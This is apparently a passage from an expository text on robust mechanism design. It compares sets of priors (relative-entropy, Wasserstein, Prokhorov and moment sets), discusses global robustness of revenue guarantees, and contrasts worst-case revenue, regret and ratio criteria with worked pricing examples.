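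The general proof, which *Kullback-Leibler Approximation for Probability Measures on Infinite Dimensional Spaces* (2013) sets out, starts from the Donsker–Varadhan formula,

D(Q‖P) = sup over f of { E_Q[f] − log E_P[exp(f)] },

where f ranges over bounded, continuous functions. Take a sequence of distributions in the ball that converges to Q. For each f, the expression in braces is at most η along the whole sequence, and it converges to its value at Q, which is therefore also at most η. Since this holds for every f, D(Q‖P) is at most η, and Q belongs to the ball.

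The conclusion extends beyond posted prices. In any incentive-compatible mechanism for selling to one buyer, the payment never falls as the buyer's value v rises, so it can jump at only countably many values. If P is continuous, these values have total probability zero under every Q in the ball, so every such mechanism has a robust guarantee. In the auctions compared earlier, revenue varies continuously with the bidders' values as long as bidders keep the same bidding strategies, so those guarantees are also robust.

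The seller can also calculate how much the guarantee falls when values slip by a given amount. If every value is δ lower than under some Q in the ball, the buyer accepts a price p only if the original value was at least p + δ. When P is uniform, this event has probability 1 − p − δ under P, and the seller needs its lowest probability over the ball. At a price of 0.5, a slip of 0.01 lowers the guarantee from 0.200 to 0.195.

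That calculation is more informative than the test, because the test can give opposite results for nearly identical reference distributions. Replacing each of the five listed values with a uniform distribution that starts at that value and is 0.001 wide makes P continuous, so a price of 0.6 passes the test. Yet if all values fall by 0.001, the seller can again count on only 0.182. Smoothing the data by a negligible amount therefore changes the test result without protecting the seller. A P that spreads probability widely around the price does protect the seller, as does a price that leaves a margin below any cluster of values.

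Drawing the price at random also protects the seller. With the mixture of prices between 0.406 and 0.5, expected revenue rises smoothly with the buyer's value instead of jumping. If every value falls by 0.01, expected revenue falls by at most 0.053 under the mixture, whatever the distribution, but it can fall by the full 0.448 under a fixed price of 0.448. Ball and Kattwinkel prove that a payoff that varies continuously with the state has a robust guarantee over every set of priors. *Robust Tournaments* (2025) uses this result to check the effort that a prize schedule guarantees in a contest.

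### What other sets allow

Ball and Kattwinkel prove that Wasserstein balls and continuous moment sets are globally robust. A continuous moment set fixes or limits the averages of continuous functions of the state, such as the mean and variance of the buyer's value. (The theorem excludes a few degenerate cases, such as a variance of zero.)

The proof uses a property called richness. If a distribution lies slightly outside a Wasserstein ball around P, mixing it with a little of P gives a distribution inside the ball. The mixture differs from the original by only a small amount of probability, so the expected value of any bounded payoff barely changes. Mixing does not work in the same way for a relative-entropy ball around a continuous P. If a distribution puts probability on single points, so does its mixture with P, and the mixture's relative entropy is still infinite.

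The table compares six sets for a seller facing a buyer whose value is uniform under P. The first five are sized so that a price of 0.5 has a guarantee of 0.200. The last set fixes the mean at 0.5 and the variance at 1/12, as under P, and the guarantee at that price is only 0.083.

| Set | What the opponent may do | Best posted price | Its guarantee | Guarantee with random prices | Globally robust? |
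|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative entropy, 0.0201 | Reweight the values that P allows | 0.448 | 0.202 | 0.203 | No |
| Contamination, weight 0.2 | Replace a fifth of P with any distribution over the values P allows | 0.500 | 0.200 | 0.200 | No |
| Total variation, 0.1 | Move a tenth of the probability anywhere | 0.450 | 0.2025 | 0.2025 | No |
| Prokhorov, 0.05 | Shift every value by up to 0.05 and move another 5% of the probability anywhere | 0.450 | 0.2025 | 0.2025 | Not always |
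| Wasserstein, 0.005 | Move values by 0.005 on average | 0.450 | 0.2025 | 0.235 | Yes |
| Mean and variance | Choose any distribution between 0 and 1 with these moments | 0.239 | 0.107 | 0.190 | Yes |

The entries in the last column follow Ball and Kattwinkel, except the one for the contamination set. That set fails because of the same artificial contract that makes the relative-entropy ball fail. A posted price has a robust guarantee over all six sets here because P is uniform. The choice among the first five sets hardly affects the best posted price.

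The choice of set matters more for a seller who can randomise the price than for one who must post a single price. Against a fixed price, a Wasserstein opponent takes the tenth of buyers whose values are just above the price and moves them just below it. These short moves add little to the Wasserstein distance. If the price may be anything from 0.377 to 0.623, no short move pushes a buyer below all the possible prices, and the guarantee rises from 0.2025 to 0.235. Relative entropy doesn't depend on how far values move, so a relative-entropy opponent can simply make low values more common. This hurts the seller at every price, so randomising gains almost nothing.

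Bergemann and Schlag (2011), in *Robust monopoly pricing*, study a seller who knows only that demand lies in a neighbourhood of a model distribution, measured with the Prokhorov metric. They find that doubt lowers the price. Their working paper, *Robust Monopoly Pricing*, adds that a seller who maximises worst-case revenue should use a single price. In the uniform example, this is because the opponent does best, whatever the price, by shifting all values down by 0.05 and moving 5% of the probability from the highest values to the lowest. The seller can then choose the best price for that one distribution.

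More doubt in a relative-entropy ball around the uniform distribution steadily lowers the best price, but a higher variance in a moment set can increase it. *Distributionally robust monopoly pricing* (2024) finds that when a seller knows only the mean, the variance and the range of values, the best price switches from low to high once the variance is large enough. In the example, the best posted price rises from 0.239 to about 0.553 when the variance rises from 1/12 to 0.15. When the variance is low, the opponent can place most buyers just below any moderately high price. A higher variance forces the opponent to put more buyers at the top of the range, where a high price still sells. *Tight tail probability bounds for distribution-free decision making* (2020) reports a similar pattern when the seller knows the mean absolute deviation instead of the variance. The worst-case profit then has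 several local maxima, and the dispersion determines which is highest.

### Screening with a known list of values

*Robust screening under ambiguity* (Pınar and Kızılkale, 2016) compares four sets of priors for a seller facing one buyer. The buyer's possible values are known and evenly spaced, and only their probabilities are uncertain. None of the four sets is a relative-entropy ball.

- **Limits on each probability.** Each value has a probability between l and u. The worst case gives the lowest values probability u and the highest values probability l, whatever the mechanism, so a posted price is best. In one of their examples, the values run from 21 to 120, l is 0.0061 and u is 0.1. The best price is then 60 or 61 and guarantees about 22.3, compared with 21 from selling to everyone at the lowest value.
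- **A known mean.** If the mean is high enough, the best mechanism is a menu in which buyers with higher values pay more for a greater chance of getting the object. In an example with 51 values between 2 and 7, a seller who insists on a posted price gives up 25–30% of the guarantee.
- **A known mean and variance.** A posted price is best under certain conditions. With values of 2, 5, 8, 11, 14 and 17, a mean of 10.1 and a variance of 2, the best price is 8 and guarantees 7.95. Outside these conditions, their numerical solutions usually combine a menu with a posted price for high values.
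- **A Euclidean ball around P.** The price that is best under P stays exactly optimal up to some positive radius.

Pınar and Kızılkale mention in a footnote that the Hellinger distance would have a better statistical justification than the Euclidean distance but does not give such a simple result.

The result for the Euclidean ball differs from the relative-entropy example, where any doubt lowers the price, because it assumes finitely many values, not because it measures distance differently. With finitely many values, only finitely many prices are worth charging, and the best one under P usually beats the next by a clear margin, so it remains the best choice when the ball is small. In the example with five equally likely values, 0.6 is the best posted price in the relative-entropy ball until the radius reaches about 0.05. When values are continuous, a slightly lower price is almost as good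 under P, so even slight doubt changes the choice.

### More than one bidder or object

The set also affects which auction is best. Koçyiğit and colleagues consider a seller who knows that the bidders' values are independent, share a distribution and lie within certain limits. The second-price auction then has the highest guarantee among auctions that always sell to the highest bidder. They have not found the best auction overall, but they prove that a second-price auction with one more bidder has at least as high a guarantee as the best auction with the original bidders.

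The result changes if values may be dependent and the seller knows only limits on their means. A second-price auction may then earn an arbitrarily small share of what the best mechanism guarantees, even with the best reserve price. Koçyiğit and colleagues propose offering the highest bidder a lottery for the object, which secures at least half of that guarantee. As with one buyer, a seller who knows little more than the mean gains a great deal from randomising.

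Other sets fix part of the distribution exactly. Carroll (2017) studied a seller of several goods who knows how the buyer's value for each good is distributed but not how these values are related, and found that selling each good separately is best. Zhang and Zhou generalise this to problems where a designer has a prior over only part of a person's private information, and give conditions under which the best mechanism ignores the rest. Ball and Kattwinkel show that sets of this kind are not globally robust either. In Carroll's problem, the guarantee fails if the known distribution of values for some good puts positive probability exactly on that good's price.

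The choice of a set of priors has to be justified by something outside the model, such as the link between relative entropy and statistical detection. The fact that a set produces a simple optimal mechanism does not justify it. Ball and Kattwinkel prove that nearly every mechanism that is best under some single prior is also the maxmin choice for some larger set. For instance, a price of 0.5 is best when values are uniform, so it is also the maxmin choice over all distributions in which at least half of buyers have values of 0.5 or more. One can construct that set by working backwards from the price, even though it sounds like a reasonable description of what a seller might know.

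### Revenue, regret or a share of the optimum

All these comparisons use a price's lowest expected revenue as the criterion. Hartline (2026), in *Robustness in Mechanism Design*, compares this criterion with two others that measure the seller's revenue against the optimum, the most that someone who knew the true distribution could earn. Regret is the optimum minus the seller's revenue, and the ratio is the seller's revenue divided by the optimum.

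In Hartline's example, a single buyer's value may follow any distribution between 1 and h. The table shows the results of the formulas for h = 10.

| Goal | Price | Lowest revenue | Lowest ratio | Highest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest guaranteed revenue | 1 | 1 | 0.10 | 9 |
| Highest guaranteed ratio | Random, from 1 to 10 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 6.97 |
| Lowest possible regret | Random, from 3.68 to 10 | 0 | 0 | 3.68 |

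A seller who wants the highest guaranteed revenue prepares for a buyer with a value of 1, because that buyer can bring in the least revenue. A seller who wants to limit regret focuses on high values, where the most revenue can be lost, and accepts earning nothing from a buyer whose value is below 3.68. A seller who sets prices to maximize the guaranteed ratio of revenue to the optimum earns 30% of the optimum whatever the buyer's value.

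Hartline prefers the ratio when the scale of values is unknown. If values can be arbitrarily small, no mechanism guarantees any revenue, and if they can be arbitrarily large, no mechanism limits regret. The ratio still separates good mechanisms from bad ones in both cases. A common objection is that adding a constant to every payoff changes the ratio but not behaviour. Hartline replies that zero has a natural meaning in these problems, which is no sale. The argument from scale is weaker for a relative-entropy ball around a known P, because the ball already rules out values far beyond those that P allows.

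The choice of criterion still matters inside such a ball. With uniform P and a radius of 0.0201, the posted price with the lowest maximum regret is about 0.497, and its regret is at most 0.022. The price with the highest guaranteed revenue, 0.448, can have a regret of 0.031. The ball contains some distributions with more high values than P and others with fewer. A seller who maximises guaranteed revenue guards only against those with fewer, while a seller who minimises regret also guards against charging too little if there are more. These two concerns nearly cancel, so doubt about P barely changes that seller's price. Bergemann and Schlag also find that doubt lowers the price under both criteria in their neighbourhoods, where minimising regret always requires a random price.

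Regret guarantees can fail just outside the set too. Ball and Kattwinkel examine a seller who minimises regret and knows only that the buyer's value lies between some lower limit and 1. In Bergemann and Schlag's 2008 solution to this problem, a seller facing a lower limit of 0.5 charges exactly 0.5 with probability 31% and otherwise draws a higher price at random. Regret is then at most 0.347 for every value in the range. But a buyer whose value is just below 0.5 never buys, so regret jumps to 0.50.

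To fix this, Ball and Kattwinkel add every distribution within a small Wasserstein distance of the original set and solve the problem again. At a radius of about 0.0053, the seller spreads that 31% over prices between 0.429 and 0.5. Regret rises to 0.358 for values of 0.5 or more and never exceeds 0.429 for lower values. If the original set is convex, the new mechanism is also optimal for a seller who penalises each distribution in proportion to its Wasserstein distance from that set. A seller whose relative-entropy ball is built around a list of past sales can use the same fix, since the enlarged set includes distributions that put weight on values not on the list.
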